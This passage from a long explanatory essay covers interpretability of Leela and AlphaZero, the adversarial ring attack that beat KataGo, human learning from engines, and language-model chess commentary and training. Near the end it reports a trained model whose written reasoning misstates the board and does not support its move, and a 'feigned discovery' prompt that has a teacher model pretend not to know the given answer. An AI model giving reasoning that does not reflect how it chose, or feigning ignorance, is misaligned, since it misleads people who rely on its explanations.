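The training objective does not explain the forgetting either. Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's self-play search on the forgotten puzzles to see what training target it would produce. The correct move received 93.1 percent of the search's visits on average and ranked first in 99.4 percent of puzzles, so the network would have received the right target if these positions had occurred in training. The search also finds the solutions in actual play, given enough simulations. It needs more simulations with the full network's policy than with the policy read from layer 13,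 because the last layer lowers the prior of the winning move. On puzzles that the network already solves, the last layer makes the search more efficient.

### A mate in one at 28.8 percent

The experiments so far trace squares, heads and broad preferences. To trace the whole computation behind one move, researchers need smaller, interpretable parts. Single activations are poor candidates because many respond to several unrelated things. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Rui Lin and colleagues, April 2026) therefore approximates every layer of a newer, stronger Leela network with a sparse replacement layer, which is easier to interpret.

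For the feed-forward parts, the replacement works in two steps:

z = the 30 largest entries of (W_E x + b_E), with all others set to 0
ŷ = W_D z + b_D

The input x is the list of activations for one square, and ŷ approximates the original part's output. The list z has 16,384 entries, called features, of which only 30 are active on any one square. Training fits the W matrices and the constants b so that ŷ comes close to the original output. A similar construction replaces the attention heads, and its features also show which squares their information comes from.

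A researcher can then collect the boards on which a feature is most active and look for what they have in common. One feature marks squares that an enemy rook covers along its row, and another marks squares with an enemy knight. Three chess players rated how consistently features respond to the same thing, on a scale from 1 to 5. Feed-forward features scored 4.15, attention features 3.73 and the network's original neurons 2.05. The panel was small, with its strongest player rated above 2100 and its weakest above 1000. The features account for more than 60 percent of the variation in the original output of every layer, but they still leave out part of the computation.

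Lin and colleagues next take a position and a move, remove each active feature in turn, and record how much the move's probability changes. They keep the features with the largest effects and connect those that influence each other. The resulting graph leads from the pieces on the board to the probability of the move.

Their main example is a position in which White can give checkmate in one move. White has the queen on h3, a bishop on d3 and pawns on f6 and g2. Black's king is in the corner on h8, with a pawn on h7, a knight on g7 and a rook on f7. The queen gives mate by taking the pawn on h7. The king can't take the queen because the bishop protects it, and the rook can't because Black's own knight stands in between. Yet the network gives this move only 28.8 percent. The highest figure, 35.8 percent, goes to taking the knight on g7 with the pawn, and taking a piece on d7 with the queen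 gets 26.1 percent.

Two parts of the graph match what a chess teacher would point out. Three attention features carry information about the bishop from square d3 to square h7. Cutting these connections lowered the probability of the mate from 28.8 percent to 23.4 percent, and a stronger intervention on the same features lowered it to 0.7 percent. The feature for squares covered by an enemy rook is active on the knight's square, g7, but not on h7. When Lin and colleagues copied its activation to h7, as if the rook defended the pawn, the probability of the mate fell to 9.3 percent.

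The third part, White's pawn on g2, has nothing to do with the mate, and a teacher would not mention it. If the pawn is removed from the board, the network gives the mate a probability of 91.7 percent. If the researchers leave the pawn in place and remove only the feature that marks g2 as holding one of White's own pawns, the mate gets 90.6 percent, and the pawn capture falls from 35.8 percent to 1.2 percent.

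Lin and colleagues attribute this to the g2 pawn's defence of the queen on h3. Without the pawn feature, a feature related to exchanging queens becomes 37 percent weaker. On their reading, the network represents the queen as safe and the position as stable, which makes an immediate attack less likely. But when they intervened on the queen-exchange feature directly, the probability of the mate rose by only 3.6 percentage points, compared with 62 for the pawn feature. Intervening on a feature for threats from enemy rooks and queens changed the probability of the pawn capture by about 3 points. The proposed steps between the pawn and the move therefore account for little of the pawn feature's clear effect.

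This failure is rare. The same network, without search, solves 99.6 percent of mate-in-one puzzles in a sample of 20,000. A search would also correct the error once it tried the queen move.

The graphs also bear on why the network prefers one move to another. Lin and colleagues compared the 100 most influential features for the network's first choice with those for its second. The two sets overlapped by 7 percent on average, and by less than 2 percent when the network strongly favoured one move. Both figures are well above the 0.2 percent expected by chance, but they suggest that the network builds most of its support for different moves separately. It may not store the reason for preferring one move to another in any single place.

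Poupart's earlier *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) also breaks Leela's activations into sparse features, but trains the autoencoders on pairs of continuations, one good and one inferior. This helps separate the features that distinguish the two continuations from those they share. Poupart interpreted the features mainly by inspecting examples, so they suggest what might distinguish a good plan but don't establish what made Leela choose it.

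### Why the winning line may not be the reason

In a forgotten puzzle, the network's activations contain a sacrifice and the checkmate that follows, but the network plays something else, usually a quiet move. Someone could fit a probe to the activations, read off the line, and report it as the network's plan. The line would be an excellent justification for the sacrifice, but the report would be wrong as a causal account of the move the network played, because the line counted against that move and something else outweighed it.

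This mistake is easy to notice, since the line doesn't begin with the move on the board. It is harder to notice when the network plays the winning move, because the line may be present without having determined the choice. Sandmann and colleagues tested this on forgotten puzzles in which the network was clearly looking ahead and layer 13 still ranked the correct move first. Cutting the connection in L12H12 removed the move from first place in 29.9 percent of them. In the other 70 percent it stayed first, so either the information arrived by another route or the move had enough support without it. Only further interventions on the same position could show which explanation was right. Even if a language model translated the activations into words accurately, the translation would not show whether the line had determined the move.

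The g2 pawn, by contrast, has to be part of a causal account of why the network ranked the pawn capture above the mate, but it doesn't justify the choice and would only confuse a student. It could help a developer find out which defensive patterns mislead the network.

Nobody can yet give an account of this kind for most moves in a normal game. The look-ahead experiments need a position with one winning line that the researchers know in advance, so they know which squares to test. The quiet knight move to f1 from the earlier example has no such line. The graphs do not need a known winning line, but people have to choose the positions, label the features and decide which connections make sense. Lin and colleagues report that language models still label features unreliably. All these accounts explain only the policy. A complete causal account of a move in a real game would have to connect the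 computation in each of the search's evaluations to the visit counts.

### The blind spot in KataGo

Search does not remove every such weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo, an open-source Go program that learned mainly from self-play and was far stronger than any human. The opponent won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although amateurs could beat it. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then surrounded them, and KataGo did not react until it was too late to save them. More search made the attack less successful but did not stop it. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help. KataGo's developers added such positions to its training, and in 2024 Tseng and colleagues tested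 this and two other defences in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* Some of the defences stopped the known attack, but newly trained opponents beat all three, mostly with other versions of the ring. The weakness had not shown up in millions of self-play games or years of victories over humans because neither KataGo nor its human opponents normally played that way.

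## What players learn from engines that give no reasons

Kellin Pelrine learned to beat KataGo by studying the games of a program that could not describe its method. Players have long learned from stronger opponents by replaying their games and working out why the moves were good. An engine that gives no reasons can therefore offer insight if players find the reasons themselves, or if they improve without finding them.

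### Reading the games

In chess, the best-known attempt to learn from such an engine is *Game Changer* (2019), a book about AlphaZero's games by the grandmaster Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) cites it for one of the patterns that people have found in these games by hand. AlphaZero tends to play on the edges of the board, with pawn moves such as a4 and h4. A commentator can easily supply a reason, such as that an advanced h-pawn takes squares away from a castled king, and that exchanging the pawn opens a file for the rook behind it.

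AlphaZero contributed only the moves to this lesson. Human analysts noticed that it kept advancing the h-pawn, and they explained this with ideas they already had. Their explanation may be a sound justification, since readers can check it on the board, but it doesn't show what in the network favoured the move. Schut and colleagues also object, correctly, that people who read the games through human concepts will mostly find human concepts. Even so, players can learn from the games that pushing the h-pawn, already an old idea in 2019, works more often than the textbooks suggest.

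Go players went through the same process earlier. A year after AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, Baker and Fan (2017) described some of the program's new moves for DeepMind in *Innovations of AlphaGo*. (Fan is Fan Hui, AlphaGo's first professional opponent.) They report that players of all levels had begun to try new moves and reconsider centuries of inherited knowledge. But DeepMind was describing the influence of its own program, and players' willingness to try new moves doesn't show that they played better. Finding out whether professionals improved required grading their moves.

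### Seven decades of professional Go

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, graded more than 5.8 million moves from professional games played between 1950 and 2021. They used only the first 60 moves of each game, because earlier work had found that humans learned from AI mainly in that stage. For each position, KataGo picked its own move and estimated the chances of winning after that move and after the human's. The Decision Quality Index is

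DQI = 100 − (W_K − W_H)

where W_K is the win rate in percent after KataGo's move and W_H the win rate after the human's. If KataGo's move leads to 52 percent and the professional's to 47, the professional's move scores 95.

The researchers then estimated how the index changed from year to year by comparing each player with the same player at other times, so that a new generation of stronger professionals would not by itself produce a trend. The index stayed nearly flat for 66 years and rose sharply after 2016 and 2017, when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol and the first superhuman programs became available.

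They also measured how early a game left known sequences of moves. If a game's first nine moves had occurred before in the database and the tenth made the sequence new, move 10 was the game's novel move, and its Novelty Index was 60 − 10 = 50. The index tends to fall over time because every new game adds to the stock of known sequences. It jumped after superhuman programs arrived, which means professionals were leaving known sequences earlier.

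A regression combines the two measures. It allows for differences between players and between move numbers, and gives these averages relative to a familiar move before superhuman AI, in percentage points:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Other moves | 0 | +0.60 |
| First novel move of a game | −0.61 | +0.50 |

Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so a gain of 0.60 points per move would add up to about 18 points, by KataGo's estimates, against an opponent who had not improved. Between two humans, the advantage would probably be smaller, because later mistakes can easily reverse it.

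Novel moves improved more than the others, from clearly worse than familiar ones to almost as good. This explains little of the overall rise, because each game has only one first novel move, and gaining half a point on one move in 60 adds less than 0.01 to the average. New moves may have helped indirectly, by making players think for themselves earlier in the game. The paper's title attributes the improvement to novelty, but Shin and colleagues leave open whether more novelty caused the better decisions.

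### Copied moves or better judgment

Shin and colleagues tested whether professionals had improved only by memorising engine moves. They removed every human move that matched KataGo's choice, about 40 percent of the total, and found that the remaining moves still improved after 2016. The quality of moves 21 to 50 also rose, although 99 percent of games have left all recorded sequences by move 21. Quality rose even for the move right after an opponent first departed from KataGo's choices, when a memorised line should have ended.

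The increase in novelty passed similar checks. It remained when the researchers counted only novel moves that differed from KataGo's choice. They also had a superhuman program play against itself and added 600,000 of its moves to the database, as if they had been played just before AlphaGo's victory, so that humans who repeated these sequences no longer counted as original. The trend hardly changed.

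These tests make it very unlikely that professionals only recited whole openings, but they are weaker evidence against memorizing shorter sequences or single moves. A Go player can learn a sequence for one corner and copy it in a new position, where the other three corners look different from any earlier game. Someone may also remember KataGo's second choice, or another engine's first choice, which the test would not count as a match. And professionals who study an engine's main line probably also study its replies to common mistakes. Still, a player needs judgment to see which remembered pattern fits a new position, so copying and understanding can't be sharply separated.

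The study's design raises two other doubts. Shin and colleagues had no comparison group of professionals who never used the programs, but the index had barely moved for 66 years, so another cause would have had to appear at about the same time as the programs. KataGo is also related to the programs the professionals studied, so the index may partly measure similarity to engine play. But KataGo is so much stronger than any human that playing more like it should mostly mean playing better.

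On this evidence, professionals learned a good deal from engines without any explanation of why one move was better than another. They got many examples, each with a score, and could test their own ideas against the engine as often as they liked.

### Ten years after AlphaGo

The grades end in 2021. Later research is mainly about style, so it can show whether professionals still play differently but not whether they still play as well.

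*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) tracks how much unsettled parts of the board depend on each other, which they call strategic tension, in professional games from 1980 to 2026. The researchers treat each connected group of stones and each contested area as a point in a network. To measure the link between two points, they add a stone at random, have KataGo re-estimate who will own each part of the board, and record how far the estimates for the two points shift together. They average this over several random stones and give more weight to links between neighbours. The tension is the largest eigenvalue of the resulting table of links, which is high when many strong links join up. Two groups joined by a link of strength w have a tension of w, while three groups all linked to each other with strength w have a tension of 2w.

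Total tension over the first 200 moves of professional games was fairly level until 2007. It began to rise in 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and has since stayed above its pre-2008 level. So professionals now leave more of the board unsettled than their predecessors did.

More tension doesn't mean better play. Beginners' games have far more tension than professionals' games, and even more than games of random moves, because beginners crowd their stones together in small fights. Among amateurs, tension falls as players get stronger. Cerioli and colleagues also found that humans make errors more often through the late middlegame, while the engines they examined seemed to keep making few. Professionals may have adopted a kind of position that engines handle better than they do.

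The link to AI is also weaker than the title suggests, because tension started rising eight years before AlphaGo. Cerioli and colleagues point out that early programs with tree search, such as Crazy Stone, appeared around then. But those programs played much worse than professionals, who had little reason to imitate them. The peak after 2016 fits AlphaGo's influence much better.

The effect on openings also looks smaller in a longer record. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, examined more than four centuries of professional games to see how the way players get information shapes their opening moves. Over that period, superhuman AI disrupted openings only modestly and briefly, according to *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026). The variety of openings had peaked in the early 1980s and was already declining before AlphaGo,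 as many small circles of players gave way to a few large ones.

This is compatible with the jump in novelty that Shin and colleagues found. When a strong new opening appears, the first games with it are novel, but once everyone has adopted it, variety is no greater than before. The quality of the moves can still stay high. In chess, 60 percent of the experts surveyed in *Mixture of Masters* (2026) agreed that intensive reliance on AI had flattened differences in style, and all of them said that surprise and variety still matter when humans play each other. The survey records opinions rather than games, and the Go record shows why a loss of variety should not be blamed on AI without looking at what came before.

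### Finding a concept that nobody has named

Players who study an engine's games pick up whatever they happen to notice. Schut and colleagues wanted to select ideas in AlphaZero's network that humans did not have and teach them to top grandmasters. Probes like those McGrath and colleagues used can't find such ideas, because someone has to define a concept before fitting a probe for it.

They replaced the definition with a comparison that AlphaZero's search makes anyway. For a given position, the search prefers one line of play and rejects others. If the chosen line pursues an idea that a rejected line neglects, some combination of activations should be higher along the chosen line. Schut and colleagues therefore look for a vector v, with one weight for each activation in a layer, that solves this problem:

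minimise Σᵢ |vᵢ| subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

Here z⁺ₜ stands for the activations t moves into the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ for the activations at the same point in a rejected one. As with the probes, the sum of absolute weights keeps v sparse. For plans that avoid something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed. (A vector of zeros would satisfy the condition as written, so in practice the left side has to exceed the right by some margin.)

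Suppose a layer had only three activations, and the lines were two steps long:

| | Chosen line | Rejected line |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | (2, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 2) |
| Step 2 | (3, 1, 2) | (2, 2, 2) |

With a required margin of 1, the solution is v = (1, 0, 0). It uses only the first activation, which gives 2 against 1 at the first step and 3 against 2 at the second. The other two activations are never higher on the chosen line.

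Schut and colleagues did much of their search for vectors in AlphaZero's layer 19, which has 16,384 activations, using lines of play only five or ten steps long. With so many weights to set and so few conditions to meet, a vector may fit by luck. To add conditions, they also used rejected lines that branch off later from the chosen one. They skipped pairs of lines that AlphaZero's search rated about equally, since its choice between them might have been arbitrary.

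The positions came from games that AlphaZero played against itself. Schut and colleagues kept 3,974 in which the final network and an earlier copy, 75 Elo weaker, preferred different moves. The network had learned whatever explained the difference late in training, when it was already very strong.

They first checked the method on strategic themes that human teachers use, such as open files and knight outposts. The inequalities held about 92 percent of the time on positions reserved for testing. When they pushed the activations slightly in the direction of a theme's vector, the network solved more puzzles on that theme. This is causal evidence that the network uses those directions, but only for themes people already knew.

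### Teaching another network, and comparing with human games

Many of the new vectors were useless for teaching, because they fitted only one position or repeated something familiar. Schut and colleagues therefore tested whether another network could learn from them. They searched for more positions, called prototypes, in which the same inequalities held, and divided these into a training set and a test set. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero whose first choice matched the final network's in fewer than 20 percent of the prototypes. They trained it to reproduce the final network's policy on the training set, then tested whether it chose the final network's moves on the test set.

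A weak network would improve after copying a stronger one on almost any positions, so the researchers trained other students on positions chosen at random from AlphaZero's games. Those students improved much less. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), the journal version of the study, reports that 50 passes through a small set of prototypes taught the concept as well as 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play training. Requiring that the student not already know the concept eliminated 97.6 percent of the candidate concepts.

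The remaining concepts also had to be new to humans. Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games through the network, then counted the independent directions in which the activations of layer 19 varied. They found 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games, although the two sets of board positions varied in about the same number of ways. This suggests that AlphaZero's games contain something the human games lack.

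For each concept, they took k of these directions from each collection and rebuilt v as closely as they could:

novelty = ‖v − v_human‖² − ‖v − v_AlphaZero‖²

The first term is the error when they use the directions from human games, and the second is the error when they use the directions from AlphaZero's games. They kept a concept only if its novelty was above zero for every k they tried. This test removed another 27.1 percent, so fewer than two candidates in a hundred survived both tests.

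The novelty test is the weaker of the two. Schut and colleagues had found the vectors in AlphaZero's games, so the directions from those games may have had an advantage. A concept can also be missing from a sample of human games even though grandmasters know it from analysis or would find it obvious once they saw it. Only human players could determine whether either is true.

### Four grandmasters

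The preprint names the four participants as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Three were rated between 2700 and 2800, and one between 2600 and 2700. Their individual scores are anonymous. Kramnik had worked on the earlier study of AlphaZero's training, so at least one of the four already knew its play very well.

Each grandmaster received puzzles for three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. In the first phase, they had two hours to choose a move for each puzzle, and they wrote down their thoughts. In the second, they spent an hour with the same puzzles and AlphaZero's solutions, which showed the main line and some alternatives from a search of up to 10,000 simulations, without comments or a name for the concept. The third phase was like the first, with new puzzles for the same concepts. The grandmasters worked at home, in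 their own time.

An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, unless the written reasoning was wrong.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

All four grandmasters improved, and their combined score rose from 25 to 47 percent. Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. The grandmasters described moves as "clever", "something new" and "not natural". In the third phase, they often mentioned AlphaZero's move and then chose another. Schut and colleagues suggest that the grandmasters had learned the idea but trusted their usual strategies more.

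### A bishop takes the long way to e3

In one of the puzzles, White must decide where to put a bishop on move nine. The grandmaster moved it to e3, a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero moves it to g5 instead. Black drives it away by moving a pawn from h7 to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3. The position is now the one the grandmaster wanted, except that Black's pawn is on h6.

In one line from the analysis, White is better if Black's pawn is on h6 but lost if it is still on h7. Black castles kingside, the players exchange knights on d4, and White's queen takes the pawn that recaptured there. Black's other knight then moves from f6 to g4, uncovering an attack on the queen by the bishop on g7. Instead of saving the queen, White takes the knight with the h-pawn, then recaptures with the bishop when Black takes the queen. White has given up a queen for a knight, a bishop and a pawn, which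 is nine points for seven by the traditional count.

A player can see why by looking at the h-file. White's pawn has left it, so the rook on h1 attacks the undefended pawn on h6. If the rook takes that pawn, White threatens checkmate on h8, because the bishop on d4 covers that square. If the pawn were on h7, the king would protect it.

This is a good justification for putting the bishop on g5, but it may not be why AlphaZero chose the move. In the main line of the search, Black takes a knight on f3 before attacking the bishop, and White keeps the queen. The grandmaster studied the lines and gave two other reasons. The pawn on h6 gives White a target for advancing the g-pawn, and it makes Black's plan of pushing the f-pawn less attractive. People worked out all three reasons by looking at the moves.

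The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept in the first phase and two of the four in the third. In one of these puzzles, White's bishop forces a rook into passive defence before White starts to play on the other side of the board. Another puzzle from the first phase has a quiet queen move that prepares to advance a pawn in front of White's own king. Schut and colleagues concede in the journal version that it may not be clear what such examples have in common. They describe the concept as improving one's pieces and restricting the opponent's while exploiting tactical weaknesses, which would fit a large share of all good chess moves. Their graph of statistical links between new and known concepts connects this one to space and to recapturing, but these links clarify the concept only slightly because the graph contains 29 percent of all possible links.

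The teaching failed with another concept, playing for space while behind in material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a first-phase puzzle, but in the third phase rejected the correct pawn advance because Black could hold on to an extra pawn. In AlphaZero's line, the rook Black needed to keep that pawn was badly placed.

### What the grandmasters' scores can support

The biggest weakness of the study is that no grandmaster practised on other puzzles as a control, although the student networks had such a control. A grandmaster who merely noticed that AlphaZero's solutions tend to be slow and surprising could have scored better in the third phase without learning any particular concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and argue that players at this level look for unusual moves anyway, which is plausible but doesn't replace a control group. They could have had half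 the grandmasters study solutions for one set of concepts and half for another, then tested everyone on both.

There were also only four puzzles per concept, so a slightly easier set in the third phase could produce a gain. Schut and colleagues assigned puzzles to the phases at random, which prevents a systematic advantage but not an accidental one. The journal version reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but the published counts of eight gains, three ties and two losses, with a net gain of 11 puzzles, give a standard error of at least 0.3. The evidence is therefore weaker than the article suggests, because the average is at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero rather than seven.

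It is also unclear how much the new knowledge helps in a game. The study measured the grandmasters' agreement with AlphaZero and did not test whether they won more often or remembered the ideas a month later. Matching AlphaZero's move is not always best for a competitor, because AlphaZero's training gives every draw the same value and assumes an equally strong opponent. In one endgame, AlphaZero, playing Black, forced an immediate draw. A grandmaster called this "practically definitely a wrong move" because other moves also drew without risk and gave White chances to make a mistake.

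The method will miss some ideas because it finds only concepts that a weighted sum of activations can express, and it looks for one concept behind each plan, though a plan may well combine several. Schut and colleagues had pushed the network's activations along the vectors for human themes to see whether its moves changed, but nobody did this with the new vectors. The new vectors may mark something that accompanies AlphaZero's plans without producing them, though a student can benefit from well-chosen examples either way.

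Players can still gain insight from these programs. Professional Go players made better moves after they began to study with engines, and four of the world's best chess players chose moves closer to AlphaZero's after studying its solutions for an hour. This resembles what Michie wanted from a teaching program, except that neither the program nor the players had to state a rule.

Schut and colleagues deliberately left out verbal explanations to avoid the errors of methods that generate them. The journal version adds that any description in ordinary language will make a new concept resemble familiar ones. Grandmasters can manage without a description because they are used to finding the point of a line themselves. A club player who saw the bishop go to g5 and the queen come off the board five moves later would probably need someone to point out the pawn on h6.

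## Language models that write from an engine's moves and lines

Programmers have tried to automate game commentary since at least 1990, when Liao and Chang described a program that wrote Chinese comments on Othello games. The early programs followed hand-written rules. Since 2018, researchers have mostly used an engine to supply moves, scores and lines, and a language model to turn them into sentences.

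### Forum comments and engine scores

GameKnot, a chess site whose members annotate their own games, provided the first large set of examples. For *Learning to Generate Move-by-Move Commentary for Chess Games* (2018), Jhamtani, Gangal and colleagues collected about 298,000 moves with comments from 11,578 games. For each move, their program lists which piece moved and where, what it captured, which enemy pieces attack it, what it attacks, and Stockfish's score before and after the move. A neural network learned to select from this list and write a comment one word at a time.

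Jhamtani and colleagues also sorted the comments by content. About 31 percent of the sentences describe the move, 8 percent judge its quality and 4 percent compare it with other moves. Another 31 percent give a plan or a reason, which comes closest to explaining the move, but the researchers left these out of the training data because they varied too much for a model to reproduce.

In a test on 100 descriptions of moves, human judges accepted 67.6 percent of the model's comments as correct, compared with 70.4 percent of comments by GameKnot members and 91.5 percent of comments from fixed templates. A template that names the piece and its new square can hardly be wrong, but it adds nothing to what the reader sees on the board. A classifier using the board to predict whether a player had described, judged or compared the move was right 33.4 percent of the time, no better than chance.

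In *Automated Chess Commentator Powered by Neural Chess Engine*, Zang, Yu and Wan (2019) also generated comments about plans. They built a small AlphaZero-style network into the commentator and trained it on 36 million moves from online games between players rated 2000 or higher, and on games against itself. For a comment about a plan, this engine plays both sides forward from the current position. The text model receives the resulting moves, boards and winning chances, with learned weights that pick out the boards worth mentioning. For a comment comparing moves, it receives the move played in the game and the move the engine would choose.

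Zang and colleagues trained the engine and the text models together, so the text models also receive the engine's internal representation of each board. On the GameKnot data, their system outperformed the earlier one on all five kinds of comment they tested. However, automatic scores for such comments are mostly based on how many words a comment shares with a human one, so a false sentence can score well if it resembles a true one.

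### Tags from Leela

Forum members often misjudge moves, and a model that imitates their comments will also imitate their misjudgments. In *Improving Chess Commentaries by Combining Language Models with Symbolic Reasoning Engines*, Lee, Wu and colleagues (2022) replaced the members' judgment but kept their language. They trained small models to extract tags from 373,919 GameKnot comments. The tags record, among other things, how good the writer thought the move was and which moves the writer suggested instead. The language model BART then learned to write the comment from the position, the move and the tags.

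When the system comments on a new move, Leela supplies the tags for move quality and suggested moves. If Leela gives its best move a 62 percent chance of winning and the move played only 40 percent, the 22-point difference puts the move near the bad end of a scale from "excellent" to "blunder". Because Leela judges the move, BART's comments can contain far better assessments than those of the people who wrote its training data.

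Crowdworkers preferred these comments to those of Jhamtani and colleagues' model in at least 72 percent of cases for each type of comment. The tags made a smaller difference, as crowdworkers chose the full system only 54 to 59 percent of the time over a version of BART that had the position but no tags. For plain descriptions, they chose the full system just 55 percent of the time over a model that was not given the board, which suggests that fluent wording strongly influenced their choices.

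A tag gives BART Leela's evaluation of a move but not the reasons for it. GameKnot members who called a move a mistake usually had a specific reason, such as an undefended knight, and BART learned to write that kind of sentence whenever the input included the tag "mistake". When the tag comes from Leela, the evaluation may depend on a line 12 plies deep, but BART still generates a reason based on what people tend to write about similar positions. This reason may be correct, but the input does not guarantee it.

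### Concepts from Leela's activations

Kim, Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models*, tried to supply some of the missing grounds. They took 21 terms from Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation, such as White's king safety and Black's passed pawns, and scored 200,000 Lichess positions on each. For every term, they fitted a linear classifier to separate the 10,000 highest-scoring positions from the 10,000 lowest, using the activations of an older Leela network just before its outputs. The classifier's weights form a vector v for the concept. If z is the list of activations for a position, the effect of a move on the concept is

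Δ = v · z(after the move) − v · z(before the move)

GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, writes the comment from the concepts that change most, an engine's evaluation, and a list of all attacks on the opponent's pieces.

In one example from Kim and colleagues, Black moves the queen to d3. GPT-4o on its own wrongly wrote that the move avoids exchanges. With the engine's evaluation, it wrote that the queen threatened to take a rook on f1 with check, which they also marked as wrong. When given the concepts "pawns", "Black's passed pawns" and "White's king safety", it wrote that the queen supports the advance of the passed pawn on c3. The GameKnot member had instead written that exchanging rooks would give more chances to attack the king.

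Five players with an average Chess.com rating of 1776 judged comments on 50 moves. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4o alone scored 0.36 for correctness. Giving it the engine's evaluation raised the score to 0.43, and also adding the concepts raised it to 0.60. The human comments scored 0.62, but they were about half as long and the judges found them much less complete.

The classifiers were right on 91 percent of test positions on average, but the test left out the middle 90 percent of positions, which made the task easier. Kim and colleagues concede that Stockfish 8's own functions would score the concepts more accurately. They prefer Leela's activations because these may capture knowledge that no human formula contains. But the classifiers learned from Stockfish 8's labels, so it is doubtful that they could pass on much other knowledge.

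A change in a concept's score is also a weak reason for a move unless the alternatives change the score less. In the earlier example of the two rooks, the score for White's rooks should go up whichever rook takes the open file.

All four commentators worked on moves that people had played. Explaining what caused such a move would require describing what the player was thinking, and an engine's score and activations contain no information about that. The comments can therefore only justify or criticize the move, however much engine data they use. The same method applied to Leela's own moves would still show only how a move changes Leela's internal representation of the board, and that change may not be what led Leela to play the move.

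### ChessCoach and Ask ChessBase

Butner's *ChessCoach* describes a program he built by connecting an AlphaZero-style engine to a second network that comments in English. He trained the engine on 44 million games against itself and estimates its rating at about 3450, on a scale where Stockfish 14 has 3550. He calls the comments "not very insightful and often wrong", though promising given the limited data. The program plays better than it comments because the second network had to learn to write from a much smaller collection of human comments.

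Ask ChessBase, a recent commercial product of this type, is an AI assistant in the chess database program ChessBase 27, which ChessBase (2026) launched in November. The company says users can ask about any position and get an evaluation in plain language with the reason for it, "backed by an engine check". For a demonstration, ChessBase opened game 8 of the world championship match between Gukesh and Sindarov and asked for both sides' plans. Within seconds, the assistant gave a verdict, an explanation of the pawn structure and a plan for each side, with Black's involving the c-file. The assistant can also use the chess program's functions, and in *When Chess Starts to Sing* (2026) ChessBase reports using it to create musicals about chess.

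An engine can check some parts of such an answer, such as whether Black stands better or whether a suggested move loses a piece. It is harder to check that Black stands better because of the c-file, since the engine returns only a score and a line.

### Rewarding moves instead of reasons

A language model could choose a move itself by reasoning in words, rather than explain a move that someone else has chosen. Reinforcement learning had brought large gains in mathematics by training models to reason this way. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, a program checks the answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Chess looks ideal for this training because an engine can grade any move.

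Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, tried it on three small open models with three to eight billion parameters. The training set contained 19,200 positions from Lichess puzzles, each with a list of the legal moves. For every position, the model wrote eight attempts. The researchers compared two rewards:

r = 1 if the move is the puzzle's solution, and 0 otherwise

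r = Q(s,a), the chance of winning after move a in position s

Q came from Google DeepMind's 270-million-parameter chess network. Suppose four of the eight attempts choose a move with Q = 0.6 and the other four choose one with Q = 0.4, and neither move is the solution. The second reward favours the better move, because 0.6 is above the group's average of 0.5. With the first reward, all eight attempts get 0, so none is above average and the model learns nothing from the position. Two of the three models failed completely with the first reward.

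The models improved with the second reward, but they levelled off at solving 25 to 30 percent of 10,000 test puzzles. Chess players rated around 1800 would solve roughly two thirds. Hwang and colleagues then trained the models to imitate 1,000 worked solutions by o3, a much stronger reasoning model from OpenAI, before reinforcement learning. The models wrote longer and more orderly analyses afterwards, but reinforcement learning did not improve their results further, and one ended up worse than before.

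Hwang and colleagues blame a lack of basic chess knowledge. When they gave the untrained models a position and up to five moves and asked for the resulting position, none of the models got any exactly right. When they removed the list of legal moves from the prompt, reinforcement learning achieved nothing. These results are good evidence that reward alone was not enough for models of this size, which had little correct chess reasoning to build on. They don't rule out that more or better examples would help, since 1,000 examples is a small number.

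The reasoning a model writes does not always support its move. In one position, a trained model could give checkmate by moving the queen to g7. It wrote that the black king was in the centre, although the king was in the corner on h8. It called the queen move "direct but risky" and then played it, but checkmate ends the game and carries no risk. The model may have picked the move only because the prompt's list of legal moves marks checkmate with a # sign. Apart from small rewards for the format and for writing in English, the training graded only the move, so a model could earn full reward even if its reasoning was nonsense.

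### C1: learning from Stockfish's lines

Tang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation*, gave their model far more examples to imitate before training it with rewards. The model, C1, started as a general language model with four billion parameters that could solve almost no chess puzzles. *ChessArena* (2025) describes a similar training sequence for two models with eight billion parameters, starting with chess conversations and game data.

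Tang and colleagues began with about 39,600 Lichess puzzles, chosen so that rare themes such as promotion to a piece other than a queen appeared often enough. Stockfish searched each position to depth 24 and returned its principal variation. The researchers then gave a teacher model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, the position, the solution, Stockfish's line, the opponent's last move, the puzzle's difficulty rating and its theme, such as "fork" or "back-rank mate". They instructed it to write four to ten sentences of analysis that arrive at the solution as if the writer did not know it, without mentioning engine scores, ratings, themes or that it had been given the answer. They call this feigned discovery prompting.

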